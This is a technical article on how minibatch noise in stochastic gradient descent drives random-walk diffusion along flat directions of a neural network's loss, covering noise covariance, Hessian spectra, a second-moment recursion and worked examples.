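# How Minibatch Noise Moves SGD Along Flat Directions of the Loss

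## Minibatch noise, curvature and flat directions

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic algorithm for training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's many parameters to make a loss small, where the loss is the average error over a set of training examples. Ordinary gradient descent computes the slope of the loss over all the examples and takes a step downhill. SGD estimates that slope from a small random sample of the examples, called a minibatch, which takes much less computation but makes every step slightly wrong. Later steps correct these errors in directions where the loss curves upward, but not in directions where it is flat.

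### The update and its noise

Write θ for the vector of all parameters, n for the number of training examples and ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on example i, so that the full loss is L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(θ). At step t, SGD draws a minibatch of B examples and updates the parameters by the rule

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/B) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ).

The sum runs over the examples in the minibatch. The gradient ∇ℓᵢ is the vector of slopes of example i's loss, one per parameter, and the learning rate η sets the step length.

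Gradient noise is the minibatch gradient minus the full-data gradient at the same parameters. It averages to zero over all possible minibatches. The covariance matrix C of one minibatch gradient describes how large the noise is in each direction and how its components vary together. The variance along a unit vector v is c = vᵀCv.

At a minimum the full gradient is zero, so whatever gradient a minibatch yields there is pure noise. Write gᵢ for the gradient of example i at the minimum. The n vectors gᵢ sum to zero, though no single one of them has to be zero. For minibatches of B distinct examples, Mulayoff and Michaeli (2024), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, derive the covariance

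C = [(n − B)/(B(n − 1))] × (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ,

where the sum now runs over the whole training set. The derivation is short. Call the matrix (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ S. Multiplying the minibatch average by its own transpose gives B products of a gradient with itself and B(B − 1) products of gradients from two different examples, all divided by B². A self-product averages to S. A cross-product averages to −S/(n − 1), because the gradients of all the examples other than i must sum to −gᵢ. Adding these up gives the formula.

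The matrix S depends on the data and the minimum, and the factor in front of it depends only on how SGD samples. That factor is 1 for a batch of one example and 0 for the full dataset. With n = 50,000 and B = 128 it is 0.00779, close to 1/128 = 0.00781. For ordinary batch sizes, the covariance therefore shrinks as 1/B, because the average of B nearly independent draws has about 1/B the variance of a single draw.

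This formula assumes sampling without replacement, so no example appears twice in a minibatch. Sampling with replacement allows repeats, and the factor is then exactly 1/B. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses that version and also gives the covariance away from a minimum, which requires subtracting 1/B times the outer product of the full gradient with itself. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) compares the two factors, which agree when B = 1 or when n is much larger than B.

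Mulayoff and Michaeli assume that every step draws afresh from the whole dataset, so consecutive minibatches are independent and may overlap. Training code more often reshuffles the dataset each epoch and goes through it once, so minibatches within an epoch are not independent. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) puts the covariance between two of them far below the variance of either one when B is much smaller than n, but small correlations can still add up over an epoch.

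### Curvature and the straight valley

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the full loss. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue λ is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. At a minimum, no eigenvalue is negative.

The loss L = ½λy², with parameters x and y and λ > 0, is a straight valley in which every point on the line y = 0 is a minimum. Its gradient is λy in the y direction and zero in the x direction, so a full-gradient step with learning rate η multiplies y by 1 − ηλ and leaves x unchanged. A displacement in y therefore decays over repeated steps if ηλ is below 2, while a displacement in x remains. The average pull back towards the minimum is called the restoring force. The x direction spans the null space of the Hessian, which is the set of directions with zero curvature at a minimum, also called the exactly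 flat directions.

If the floor instead rises very gently along x, there is a restoring force in both directions, but the one along x is much weaker. The squared displacement decays over a relaxation time of about 1/(2ηλ) steps. At a learning rate of η = 0.1, that is 5 steps for a curvature of λ = 1 and 5 million steps for a curvature of one millionth. Over a run of 100,000 steps, the weaker force would undo only about 1% of a displacement. A direction is nearly flat if its curvature is positive but its relaxation time is longer than training, so the definition depends on the learning rate and the length of the run as much as on the loss.

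The Hessian also describes the loss only locally and to second order. The loss x⁴, for example, has zero curvature at the origin but rises on both sides. The floor of a valley can also bend, so the null space can differ between nearby points. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, had to deal with both effects when they moved trained networks along their flat directions. After each small step inside the null space, they ran a few steps of gradient descent to restore the network's outputs, and they recomputed the null space whenever the loss rose past a threshold.

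### Why flat directions are so common

One reason for flat directions is that a network can have more parameters than training examples. For a network with P parameters and n training examples, each with a single number as its target, fitting one example exactly means solving one equation in P unknowns. The solutions typically form a surface of dimension P − 1. Each further example removes one more dimension, which leaves a surface of dimension P − n on which the network fits every example. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves this for squared error and smooth activation functions, though the targets may first have to be changed by an arbitrarily small amount to rule out coincidences among the equations. Where the equations are independent, the Hessian at every point of the surface has n positive eigenvalues and P − n zero eigenvalues. A connected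 curve or surface on which the loss is at its minimum everywhere is called a manifold of minimisers.

In the smallest example, a network with two parameters, a and b, outputs abx and is trained on one data point to output 1 when x = 1. The loss is ½(ab − 1)², and its minimisers form the curve ab = 1. At a = b = 1 the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0, and the zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve. At a = 2, b = ½ the loss is also zero and the direction along the curve is still flat, but the other eigenvalue is 4.25. Minimisers on the same manifold can therefore differ a great deal in how steeply the loss rises around them.

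This example also has a symmetry, since multiplying a by any nonzero factor and dividing b by it leaves the output unchanged. Such symmetries are a separate source of flatness, which Kühn and Rosenow (2026) study in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*. They start from a linear network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs (460 weights), at a minimum where it reproduces a copy of itself. The next layer can undo any invertible transformation of the hidden layer, so 400 of the 460 directions are exactly flat. They then gradually introduce the ReLU nonlinearity, which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Twenty directions stay exactly flat, those that scale up one unit's incoming weights and scale down its outgoing weights to match. Nearly all of the other 380, which were flat because of the linear network's symmetry,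 acquire a small positive curvature that grows as the square of the nonlinearity's strength.

Counting parameters and examples does not fully explain the mass of near-zero eigenvalues. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, points out that they persist when examples far outnumber parameters, and even for the expected loss over the whole data distribution, where the counting argument gives no bound. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) separates two sources of zero eigenvalues in networks whose units square their input. Rotations of the hidden layer produce some of them with or without surplus parameters. Others appear only with surplus parameters, and their directions do not run along the manifold of solutions. The loss has zero curvature in these directions but still rises away from the minimum, as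 x⁴ does.

### What measured spectra look like

A Hessian's spectrum is the list of its eigenvalues. In trained networks, the spectrum typically has a few large eigenvalues and many near zero. Arjevani traces this pattern back to 1998 work by LeCun and colleagues, and others have since found it across many architectures and datasets. In classifiers, the number of isolated large eigenvalues tends to match the number of classes.

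In one of the more detailed recent measurements, Kühn and Rosenow trained a fully connected ReLU network with 410,880 parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. They first rescaled the inputs so that 100 directions in the data carried nearly all the variation. A linear version of the network would have 900 directions of high curvature, about 0.2% of the total, and the trained network came close to this. Apart from nine outliers, its 900 steepest directions lay almost wholly outside the space of (approximate) symmetries, and the directions after them lay almost wholly inside it. Kühn and Rosenow computed only the 5,000 leading eigenvectors, but these covered 95% of the 900 steep directions, leaving 5% for the remaining 400,000 or so. The break is sharp partly because of the rescaling, and with the original inputs the transition is smoother.

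Other networks have no gap between steep and flat directions. Huang and colleagues computed the complete Hessian spectrum for small recurrent networks with 4,611 parameters, trained to hold three bits in memory. Their loss measured how far the outputs drift from those of the trained network, so the trained network was exactly at a minimum. The participation ratio, a standard estimate of how many directions account for most of the curvature, was about 23. Yet the eigenvalues declined smoothly over some nine orders of magnitude, so the number of flat directions depends on the chosen cutoff. For SGD, the relaxation time gives a natural cutoff, which varies with the learning rate and the length of training.

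Very large models may not be at a minimum at all. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated spectra for language models of up to about 120 billion parameters. They again found isolated large eigenvalues in the smaller Pythia models. In the largest model, an open-weight model from OpenAI, they found very large negative eigenvalues, which correspond to directions where the loss curves steeply downward. They evaluated this model on Wikipedia text without knowing what OpenAI had trained it on, and they call the result only indicative. A theory of noise around a minimum fits small networks trained to convergence much better than a model like this one.

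### When single examples disagree

At a minimum the average gradient is zero, but the gradients of individual examples need not be. Mulayoff and Michaeli distinguish two kinds of minima. At a regular minimum, no single example's loss curves downward, but the single-example gradients may be non-zero as long as they cancel. An interpolating minimum is a regular minimum where every example's gradient is zero, so each example's loss is at its own minimum. The formula for C therefore gives zero noise at interpolating minima. Ziyin and colleagues note that the noise is zero at any point of zero training loss if the individual losses cannot be negative.

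The shape of the full loss does not determine whether minibatch noise acts along its flat directions. For example, the loss ½λy² of the straight valley could be the average over two training examples. If each example has the loss ½λy², their gradients are always equal, and SGD with B = 1 is ordinary gradient descent. If one has the loss ½λy² + ax and the other ½λy² − ax, the average is still ½λy², with the same floor and the same Hessian, but every step now moves x by ηa in one direction or the other, and the noise variance along the floor is a².

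If minibatch noise moves the parameters along the valley floor, the consequences go beyond the training loss. Up the valley walls, the random pushes and the restoring force can balance, and the parameters may then approach a stationary distribution, a probability distribution over parameters that one more SGD step leaves unchanged. Along the floor, there is no restoring force to balance the noise. *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026) notes that networks that fit the training data equally well can give different predictions on unseen inputs, and the curve ab = 1 shows that the loss can be steeper around some points on the floor than around others. If noise left the parameters in some parts of the floor more often than in others, SGD would reach some equally good solutions more often because of the algorithm, not the loss. This effect is called implicit regularisation.

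Existing work gives apparently opposite accounts of how SGD moves along flat directions. Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that at a regular minimum the parameters perform a random walk in the null space, without drift or limit, whenever some example's gradient has a component there. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* reports, from models with one or two parameters, that noise disappears along flat directions and that SGD can get stuck on them. In *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) measure the noise in trained networks and find most of it in the steep directions, which leaves little for the flat ones. But a little noise can matter over a long run if nothing opposes it.

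## The second-moment recursion in sharp and flat directions

The second-moment recursion describes how the restoring force and the noise together determine how far SGD strays from a minimum. The second moment is the squared distance from the minimum, averaged over all the minibatches SGD might draw. If a thousand copies of a network start from the same parameters and each trains on its own random minibatches, the average of their squared distances is a good estimate of the second moment.

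### The recursion along one direction

Pick one direction in parameter space and let z be the displacement from the minimum along it. Suppose that the loss on example i is quadratic in z, with slope gᵢ and curvature hᵢ at z = 0. The slopes average to zero over the training set, because z = 0 is a minimum, and the curvatures average to λ. If the examples in a minibatch have average slope g and average curvature h, the minibatch gradient at z is g + hz, and one step of SGD gives

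zₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηh)zₜ − ηg.

Across minibatches, the slope g has mean zero and variance c, and the curvature h has mean λ and variance Γ, the curvature noise. Assume that SGD samples with replacement, so that each minibatch is independent of all earlier ones. The current minibatch is then independent of zₜ, which only earlier minibatches have influenced.

Squaring the update gives

zₜ₊₁² = (1 − ηh)²zₜ² − 2ηg(1 − ηh)zₜ + η²g².

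The second moment follows by averaging each term. The factor 1 − ηh has mean 1 − ηλ and variance η²Γ, so its square averages (1 − ηλ)² + η²Γ. The last term averages η²c. The middle term averages to zero for runs that start at the minimum, because their mean displacement stays at zero. (It also averages to zero for other starting points if slope and curvature are uncorrelated across examples, which the solutions below assume.) With S(t) for the second moment at step t, which is a number here and not the matrix S used earlier, the result is

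S(t+1) = [(1 − ηλ)² + η²Γ] S(t) + η²c.

At each step, the factor in brackets, which we call r, scales the existing squared displacement, and fresh noise adds η²c. The long-run behaviour depends on whether r is below 1, exactly 1 or above 1.

### Positive curvature and the plateau

The factor r is below 1 if ηΓ < λ(2 − ηλ). The second moment then approaches a finite value S∞, and setting S(t+1) equal to S(t) gives

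S∞ = ηc / [λ(2 − ηλ) − ηΓ].

Each step multiplies the gap between S(t) and S∞ by r, so S(t) = S∞ + rᵗ[S(0) − S∞]. If the learning rate is small and the curvature noise is weak, the plateau variance is about ηc/(2λ) and r is about 1 − 2ηλ. The gap then shrinks to 37% of its initial size in one relaxation time, about 1/(2ηλ) steps. The noise alone adds η²c per step, so in one relaxation time it would produce a variance of ηc/(2λ), about the same as the plateau. Well before one relaxation time has passed, the curvature has almost no effect on S(t).

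*Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (2019) gives the same solution without curvature noise, and shows that raising the learning rate, up to 1/λ, reaches the plateau sooner but also makes it higher. The plateau's height is inversely proportional to the batch size B.

*Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2020) compares the plateau with the one from the usual continuous-time theory, which treats SGD as a smooth process with infinitely small steps. The continuous-time theory gives ηc/(2λ), while the discrete recursion without curvature noise gives ηc/[λ(2 − ηλ)]. The discrete plateau is about 5% higher at ηλ = 0.1 and twice as high at ηλ = 1. As ηλ approaches 2, it goes to infinity, while the continuous-time plateau stays finite. The discrete result does not need Gaussian noise, and Liu and colleagues found that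 it fitted simulations with skewed and heavy-tailed noise equally well.

With many directions, the plateau becomes a matrix Σ of second moments that solves ΣH + HΣ − ηHΣH = ηC. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that the linearised recursion converges to a unique solution if every eigenvalue of I − ηH lies strictly between −1 and 1. An exactly flat direction breaks this condition because it gives I − ηH an eigenvalue of 1. Liu and colleagues assume that no such direction exists, and justify this by the common practice of adding a small penalty on the squared size of the parameters, which raises every Hessian eigenvalue by the same amount. Whether a small penalty stops the spreading depends on the relaxation time, as the worked example below shows.

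### Zero curvature

If λ and Γ are both zero, r is exactly 1 and the recursion only adds:

S(t) = S(0) + η²ct.

The motion is a random walk in which the second moment grows linearly without limit, so the typical distance grows as the square root of the number of steps. The two-example valley of the previous section behaves this way. Its examples have slopes a and −a along the floor, so c = a² for single-example batches.

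If λ is zero but Γ is positive, r is 1 + η²Γ and the growth is exponential:

S(t) = rᵗS(0) + (c/Γ)(rᵗ − 1).

At η = 0.1 and Γ = 0.01, the second moment doubles about every 6,900 steps. Even without gradient noise at the minimum (c = 0), the expected squared distance from the minimum grows for a run that starts slightly off it, though this growth can come from a few runs that travel very far while most move back toward it.

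If the average curvature is zero and Γ is positive, some examples must curve upward and others downward. This can't happen at a regular minimum, where no single example curves downward, because curvatures that are never negative average to zero only if they are all zero. If the curvatures of single examples lie between 0 and some maximum h_max, their variance is at most λ(h_max − λ), so the curvature noise shrinks toward zero as λ does. A nearly flat direction at a regular minimum therefore still has a plateau, however distant, as long as ηh_max is below about 2B.

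### Why the null space separates at a regular minimum

Real networks have many directions at once, and noise in one could in principle affect another. Mulayoff and Michaeli's theorem settles when this happens. Mulayoff and Michaeli replace each example's loss by its second-order expansion around a minimum θ*, with gradient gᵢ and Hessian Hᵢ. The update becomes

θₜ₊₁ − θ* = [I − (η/B) Σ Hᵢ](θₜ − θ*) − (η/B) Σ gᵢ,

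where both sums run over the minibatch. This is the one-dimensional update with matrices in place of numbers.

Let v be a vector in the null space of the full Hessian H. Since Hv = 0, the average of the single-example curvatures vᵀHᵢv is vᵀHv = 0. At a regular minimum, no Hᵢ has a negative eigenvalue, so none of these curvatures is negative and all of them must be zero. Because each Hᵢ is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, vᵀHᵢv = 0 implies Hᵢv = 0. Every example's Hessian therefore maps the whole null space of H to zero.

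Two consequences follow. A displacement along the null space produces no force on anything, because every Hᵢ erases it. And because the matrices Hᵢ are symmetric, the forces that they produce from other displacements have no component in the null space. Write qₜ for the part of θₜ − θ* in the null space and uᵢ for the part of gᵢ in it. What remains of the update there is

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ − (η/B) Σ uᵢ.

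The step no longer depends on the position, and qₜ does not affect how the remaining directions evolve. The two parts share the same minibatches, so their steps can be correlated even though neither position affects the other.

To see how this fails without regularity, suppose two examples have the losses ½λy² + bxy and ½λy² − bxy. Their average is again ½λy², which is flat in x and steep in y, and both gradients vanish at the origin. But away from y = 0, the two losses have slopes by and −by in the x direction, so any spread in y drives random motion in x. The minimum is not regular because each loss curves downward in some direction.

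### The proof of linear growth

The mean of qₜ over many runs never changes, because the gradients gᵢ sum to zero over the training set, so their null-space parts uᵢ do too, and the average step is zero. A single run does move, and a short proof shows that its expected squared distance from the starting point grows linearly with the number of steps.

Call the step sₜ = (η/B) Σ uᵢ. Expanding the square of qₜ − sₜ gives

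‖qₜ₊₁‖² = ‖qₜ‖² − 2qₜ·sₜ + ‖sₜ‖².

The position qₜ depends only on minibatches drawn before step t, and sₜ depends only on the minibatch at step t. Since the minibatches are independent, the average of the product qₜ·sₜ is the product of the two averages, and the average of sₜ is zero. The cross term disappears. (This step fails if SGD reshuffles the data each epoch, because successive minibatches are then dependent.)

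The average of ‖sₜ‖² is η² times the sum of the noise variances over the null-space directions. Mulayoff and Michaeli draw B distinct examples per minibatch, so the formula for the noise covariance from the previous section applies, with its sampling factor (n − B)/(B(n − 1)). If G is the mean squared null-space gradient, (1/n) Σ ‖uᵢ‖² over the whole training set, each step adds

η² × [(n − B)/(B(n − 1))] × G

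to the expected squared distance. Adding up t identical steps gives

E‖qₜ‖² = ‖q₀‖² + t × η² × [(n − B)/(B(n − 1))] × G.

This equality holds for every t and requires neither Gaussian noise nor a small learning rate. The distance grows without limit if and only if at least one example has a non-zero gradient in the null space. At an interpolating minimum, G is zero and qₜ stays at its initial value. The theorem does not establish whether G is positive in real networks.

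### A worked example

With η = 0.1, B = 32, n = 50,000 and a mean squared null-space gradient of 0.01, the sampling factor is 0.0312 and each step adds 0.01 × 0.0312 × 0.01 = 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ to the expected squared distance. After 100,000 steps the total is 0.31, which gives a root-mean-square distance of 0.56.

A single step has a root-mean-square length of 0.0018. The steps point in random directions and mostly cancel, so after 100,000 steps the distance is about 316 step lengths (the square root of 100,000), or 0.56 units. If they all pointed the same way, they would cover 177 units. Doubling the learning rate doubles the distance, and quadrupling the batch size halves it. The number of flat directions affects the distance only through G, so for the same G the squared distance is 0.31 whether it lies along one direction or is spread over a million.

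To see what curvature changes, put the same noise (c = 3.1 × 10⁻⁴) into a single direction and vary λ, without curvature noise:

| Curvature λ | Relaxation time (steps) | Root-mean-square distance at the plateau | Root-mean-square distance after 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 50,000 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5 million | 4.0 | 0.56 |
| 0 | none | none | 0.56 |

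The steep direction reaches its plateau almost at once and stays within 0.004 of the minimum. With λ = 10⁻⁶, the plateau is seven times as far out as the run gets. The distance is the same to two digits as with no curvature, and the squared distance is only about 1% smaller. A penalty on the parameters that adds 10⁻⁴ to every curvature turns an exactly flat direction into the one in the table's second row and cuts the distance by about a third. Such a penalty eventually removes flat directions, but its effect on a run of this length is modest.

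The formula also assumes that the flat direction stays flat over the whole distance. If the valley floor is the curve ab = 1, moving 0.56 in a straight line from a = b = 1 along the null space reduces ab to 0.84 and raises the loss from zero to about 0.012. The gradient then pulls the parameters back toward the curve. The theorem applies only near one point of the curved floor, and 0.56 may already be too far.

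### Stability in the other directions

The one-dimensional recursion also says how large the learning rate may be in a direction with positive curvature. The condition for r < 1 rearranges to

η < 2λ/(λ² + Γ).

Without curvature noise, the stability condition is η < 2/λ, the classical limit for full-batch gradient descent. Curvature noise lowers this limit, and Mulayoff and Michaeli show that the second moment diverges if the learning rate exceeds the lowered limit in the steepest direction. Their exact threshold can be lower still, because noise can pass between steep directions. Like the classical limit, it is 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, but the matrix also contains the variation of the single-example Hessians. Below the threshold, the second moment in the complement of the null space stays finite.

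The theorem builds on *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, in which Ma and Ying (2021) derived the matrix recursion for interpolating minima but could state the stability condition only as a large optimisation problem. Mulayoff and Michaeli reduced that problem to an eigenvalue calculation and proved that a larger batch never lowers the threshold. They then trained small one-hidden-layer networks on MNIST images of handwritten digits, choosing the starting point so that SGD would settle close to the limit of stability. The largest curvature at the final minimum was practically 2/η with batches of 32 or more, as for full-batch gradient descent, but far below 2/η with batches of one or two.

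Many moderate curvatures can also make training unstable together. In *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability*, Agarwala and Pennington (2024) analyse the errors on the training examples instead of the parameters. For squared error, with every curvature well below 2/η, they find that noise makes training unstable when η/(2B) times the sum of the linearised model's curvatures reaches about 1. At η = 0.1 and B = 32, the sum must reach about 640. Exactly flat directions add nothing to the sum, so a network can be stable in this sense while its parameters wander along them.

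### An equation for the whole distribution

The recursion describes only the second moment. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, derive an equation for the entire probability distribution of the parameters. They begin with an exact identity: the probability of being at θ after a step is the sum, over all earlier positions, of the probability of having been there times the probability that a random minibatch moves the parameters from there to θ. Expanding this in powers of the learning rate gives a discrete Fokker–Planck equation, the name physicists use for equations that describe how a probability density drifts and spreads. With ρₜ for the density and ∂ₖ for the derivative along parameter k, it reads

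ρₜ₊₁ = ρₜ + η Σₖ ∂ₖ(ρₜ ∂ₖL) + (η²/2) Σₖₗ ∂ₖ∂ₗ(Mₖₗ ρₜ) + terms of order η³.

The η term moves probability downhill, and the η² term spreads it out. Mₖₗ is the average product of components k and l of the minibatch gradient. The usual alternative is a Langevin equation, which models SGD as a particle that random forces push around in a fixed landscape. It uses the noise covariance C in place of M. C leaves out the outer product of the full gradient with itself, which has the same order in η as the noise term that the Langevin equation keeps.

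On a quadratic loss, the discrete equation gives the plateau ηc/[λ(2 − ηλ) − ηΓ] found above, while the Langevin version gives ηc/(2λ − ηΓ). The error can be qualitative. At η = 1, λ = 1 and Γ = 1.5, the Langevin variance settles at 2c, while the true second moment grows by half at every step. The term missing from the Langevin version is the square of the average gradient, which is zero along a flat floor, so both versions give η²ct in an exactly flat direction without curvature noise. The correction that gives the paper its title therefore matters for steep directions, but the argument for unlimited spreading along flat ones does not depend on it.

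Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, start from the same kind of identity and derive coupled equations for the mean and covariance of the parameters. Their equations also keep the instability at λ = 2/η, which standard continuous-time approximations lose, and curvature noise again lowers the limit. They tested the equations by training 256 copies of a small network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, running each for 200 steps from the same partly trained parameters. At low and intermediate noise, the predicted total variance was within 10% of the measured one over two orders of magnitude. This total combines flat and steep directions, so it cannot show whether the prediction is right for each separately. The predictions worsened with very small batches, where the distribution of losses across the copies developed a heavy tail.

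### The variance formula and its small constant

Ignashin and colleagues then solve the recursion direction by direction. They assume that the minibatch Hessian is nearly diagonal in the eigenbasis of the average Hessian, that its entries fluctuate independently and that η times the largest curvature is below 1. Their further assumption concerns the noise itself: along a direction of curvature λ, the variance c is γ(λ + ε), where γ is a constant that they estimate from data and ε is a small positive number. For runs that start at the critical point, the variance after t steps is

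S(t) = ηγ(λ + ε) × (1 − rᵗ) / (2λ − ηm),

where m = λ² + Γ is the mean squared minibatch curvature and r is the same factor as before. This is the one-dimensional solution with γ(λ + ε) in place of c.

In steep directions, the formula gives a second moment that plateaus at about ηγ/2 regardless of the curvature, because noise and restoring force grow in the same proportion. In nearly flat directions, the second moment grows linearly, as γη²(λ + ε)t. At λ = 0 this growth comes entirely from ε, so without ε the formula predicts no motion in a flat direction free of curvature noise.

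Ignashin and colleagues have no independent argument for the size of ε. They introduce it to deal with negative eigenvalues, for which a noise variance of γλ would be negative. Liu and colleagues had already drawn the opposite conclusion from the same proportionality, finding that noise exactly proportional to the Hessian causes no spread in the null space, whereas noise with a component in every direction causes unlimited spread there. Before Ignashin and colleagues substitute γ(λ + ε) for the noise variance, their general recursion gives growth of η²ct for whatever noise a flat direction has, in agreement with Mulayoff and Michaeli. So the growth law is sound, but the formula with ε is not evidence that flat directions have any noise.

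### What the experiments measured

The small experiments did look at flat directions. Ignashin and colleagues trained a 386-parameter network on MNIST and a 960-parameter language model on Shakespeare's text, where the task was to replace each character with its neighbour in the alphabet. Both networks are small enough to compute the full Hessian. From one reference point in the MNIST network, they launched 1,000 independent SGD runs and measured the spread of the runs along each eigenvector of the Hessian. They did the same for the language model with an ensemble of runs.

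In both networks the variance in steep directions soon stopped growing, while it kept rising in directions with near-zero or slightly negative curvature. The predicted order of the variances across directions matched the measurements well, but the formula does not determine their overall scale. In the slightly negative directions, the loss itself pushes the parameters away from the reference point. The resulting exponential growth initially looks just like the linear growth of a random walk, so spreading in these directions does not by itself prove diffusion along a flat floor. Sampling without replacement, as in ordinary training, also produced much less spread.

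In the larger test, Ignashin and colleagues trained NanoGPT, a compact implementation of a GPT-style language model, with 6.6 million parameters on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Training ran for about 5,150 steps, until the validation loss levelled off at 6.63. In the usual natural-logarithm units, that corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 760 for the correct next token, so the model had learned little. After 100 more steps with the full gradient, they started 50 runs at each of three learning rates (0.001, 0.005 and 0.01). The runs lasted 500 to 1,000 steps, and the researchers tracked the 20 steepest directions they could find.

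The steep directions behaved as the recursion predicts. At the lowest learning rate, the variance levelled off with a time constant of 9 to 11 steps, consistent with 1/(2ηλ) for a curvature near 50. Ignashin and colleagues estimated γ once, at this learning rate, and used the same value for the other two. The median error of the full formula was below 10%. The Langevin version, which omits the ηλ² term, was about 23% too low at the highest learning rate, close to the shortfall that the omission implies.

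The test is weaker evidence for the claim that the plateau does not depend on curvature. The 20 curvatures ran only from 46.5 to 55.8, a range of 20%. The claim relies on the assumption that the ratio of noise to curvature is constant, but this ratio varied by about 23% from direction to direction. A plateau that fell as 1/λ would be hard to tell from a constant one over so narrow a range.

The experiment did not measure any flat directions. Ignashin and colleagues state that they could not test the diffusive regime at this scale because the Hessian at their reference point had negative eigenvalues, so the point was not a true minimum. At a learning rate of 0.001, only a direction with curvature well below 1 would still be far from its plateau after 500 steps, and the flattest direction they followed had a curvature of 46.5.

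## When there is noise in a flat direction at all

SGD can take a random walk along an exactly flat direction only if at least one training example's gradient has a component in that direction. The loss depends on the parameters only through the network's predictions, which limits how often this can happen.

### One example's gradient and Hessian

Write f(θ) for the network's prediction on one example, a single number for now, and φ(f(θ), y) for the loss when the target is y. With φ′ and φ″ for the first and second derivatives of φ with respect to the prediction, the chain rule gives the example's gradient and Hessian:

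gradient = φ′∇f

Hessian = φ″∇f∇fᵀ + φ′∇²f

For the squared error ½(f − y)², φ′ is the error f − y and φ″ is 1. For the logistic loss, the usual choice with two classes, φ″ is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. This is positive whenever f is finite.

Along a unit vector v, the slope of an example's loss is φ′(v·∇f). If a small move along v changes no prediction to first order, v·∇f is zero for every example, so every slope is zero. Minibatch noise is then zero along v, whatever the loss function and however badly the network fits.

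Symmetries produce flat directions with no minibatch noise. In the model that outputs abx, an example with x = 1 and any target y has gradient (ab − y)(b, a). This is always perpendicular to (a, −b), the direction that keeps the product ab constant. The same holds in a ReLU network for the exactly flat directions that scale a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down.

Now suppose that the full loss has zero curvature along v. Averaged over the training set, the two Hessian terms must then satisfy

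mean of φ″(v·∇f)² + mean of φ′vᵀ(∇²f)v = 0.

If φ″ is positive on every example, the first mean cannot be negative, and it is zero only if v·∇f is zero on every example. So if the second mean is zero, there is no noise along v. The second mean is zero in any model that is linear in its parameters, because ∇²f is zero there. Linear regression with squared error therefore never has noise in an exactly flat direction, even if its labels contradict each other. At an interpolating minimum, φ′ is zero on every example, so the second mean and the noise are both zero.

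Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove a version of this result for a nonlinear network. The network has one hidden layer with a piecewise linear activation, a fixed output layer and a clipped output, so that every prediction misses its target by at least some δ. Near a minimum where no prediction misses by more than δ + ε, the average outer product of the single-example gradients lies between δ² times and (δ + ε)² times the Hessian. The upper bound means there is no noise in directions where the curvature is zero. The network is locally linear in its trainable parameters almost everywhere, so the ∇²f term is zero here too.

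With several outputs, φ′ becomes a vector and φ″ a matrix. For softmax cross-entropy, this matrix has one zero eigenvalue, because adding the same constant to every output leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The loss gradient has no component in that output direction, so the conclusion still holds.

An exactly flat direction can therefore have noise only if φ″ is zero on the examples that push the parameters along it, so that their loss is linear in the prediction, or if the φ′∇²f term is negative on average and exactly cancels the φ″ term.

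### Noise through cancellation

With squared error, the slopes of the losses on individual examples can cancel without being zero, as a model with a single parameter x shows. Let the model's two weights be cos x and sin x, and give it two training inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with target 0. The predictions are cos x and sin x, so the losses are ½cos²x and ½sin²x. Their average is ¼ at every x, so the training loss is flat. The slopes of the two losses are −½sin 2x and +½sin 2x, which average to zero but are individually nonzero at almost every x, so SGD with B = 1 moves there.

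At 45 degrees, each example's φ″ term of ½ cancels its φ′∇²f term of −½. Each example has a slope of size ½ and no curvature, so the minimum is regular and Mulayoff and Michaeli's random walk applies. At 22.5 degrees, the two examples have curvatures of −0.71 and +0.71, which cancel only in the average, so the minimum is not regular.

This model has a flat direction because the average loss is rotationally symmetric, although the losses on single examples are not. This symmetry requires the two inputs to have exactly the same length. If one were slightly longer, the average loss would vary with the angle and exert a weak restoring force on SGD. In a real network, the gradients of single examples would cancel this exactly only if the data were similarly balanced and the errors at the minimum were non-zero.

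### Conflicting labels under absolute error

Absolute error, |f − y|, is linear in the prediction on either side of the target, so φ″ is zero except at the target. Consider a model whose only parameter, x, is its prediction, and a dataset in which half the labels are +1 and half are −1. The average loss is 1 for every x between −1 and 1, because moving x toward one label moves it away from the other by the same amount. Outside the interval, the loss rises with slope 1.

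With a batch size of 1, each step inside the interval is +η if SGD draws a +1 label and −η if it draws a −1 label. The noise variance there is c = 1 and the curvature is zero, so x follows a random walk. Beyond either edge, the next step moves x back toward the interval whichever label SGD draws.

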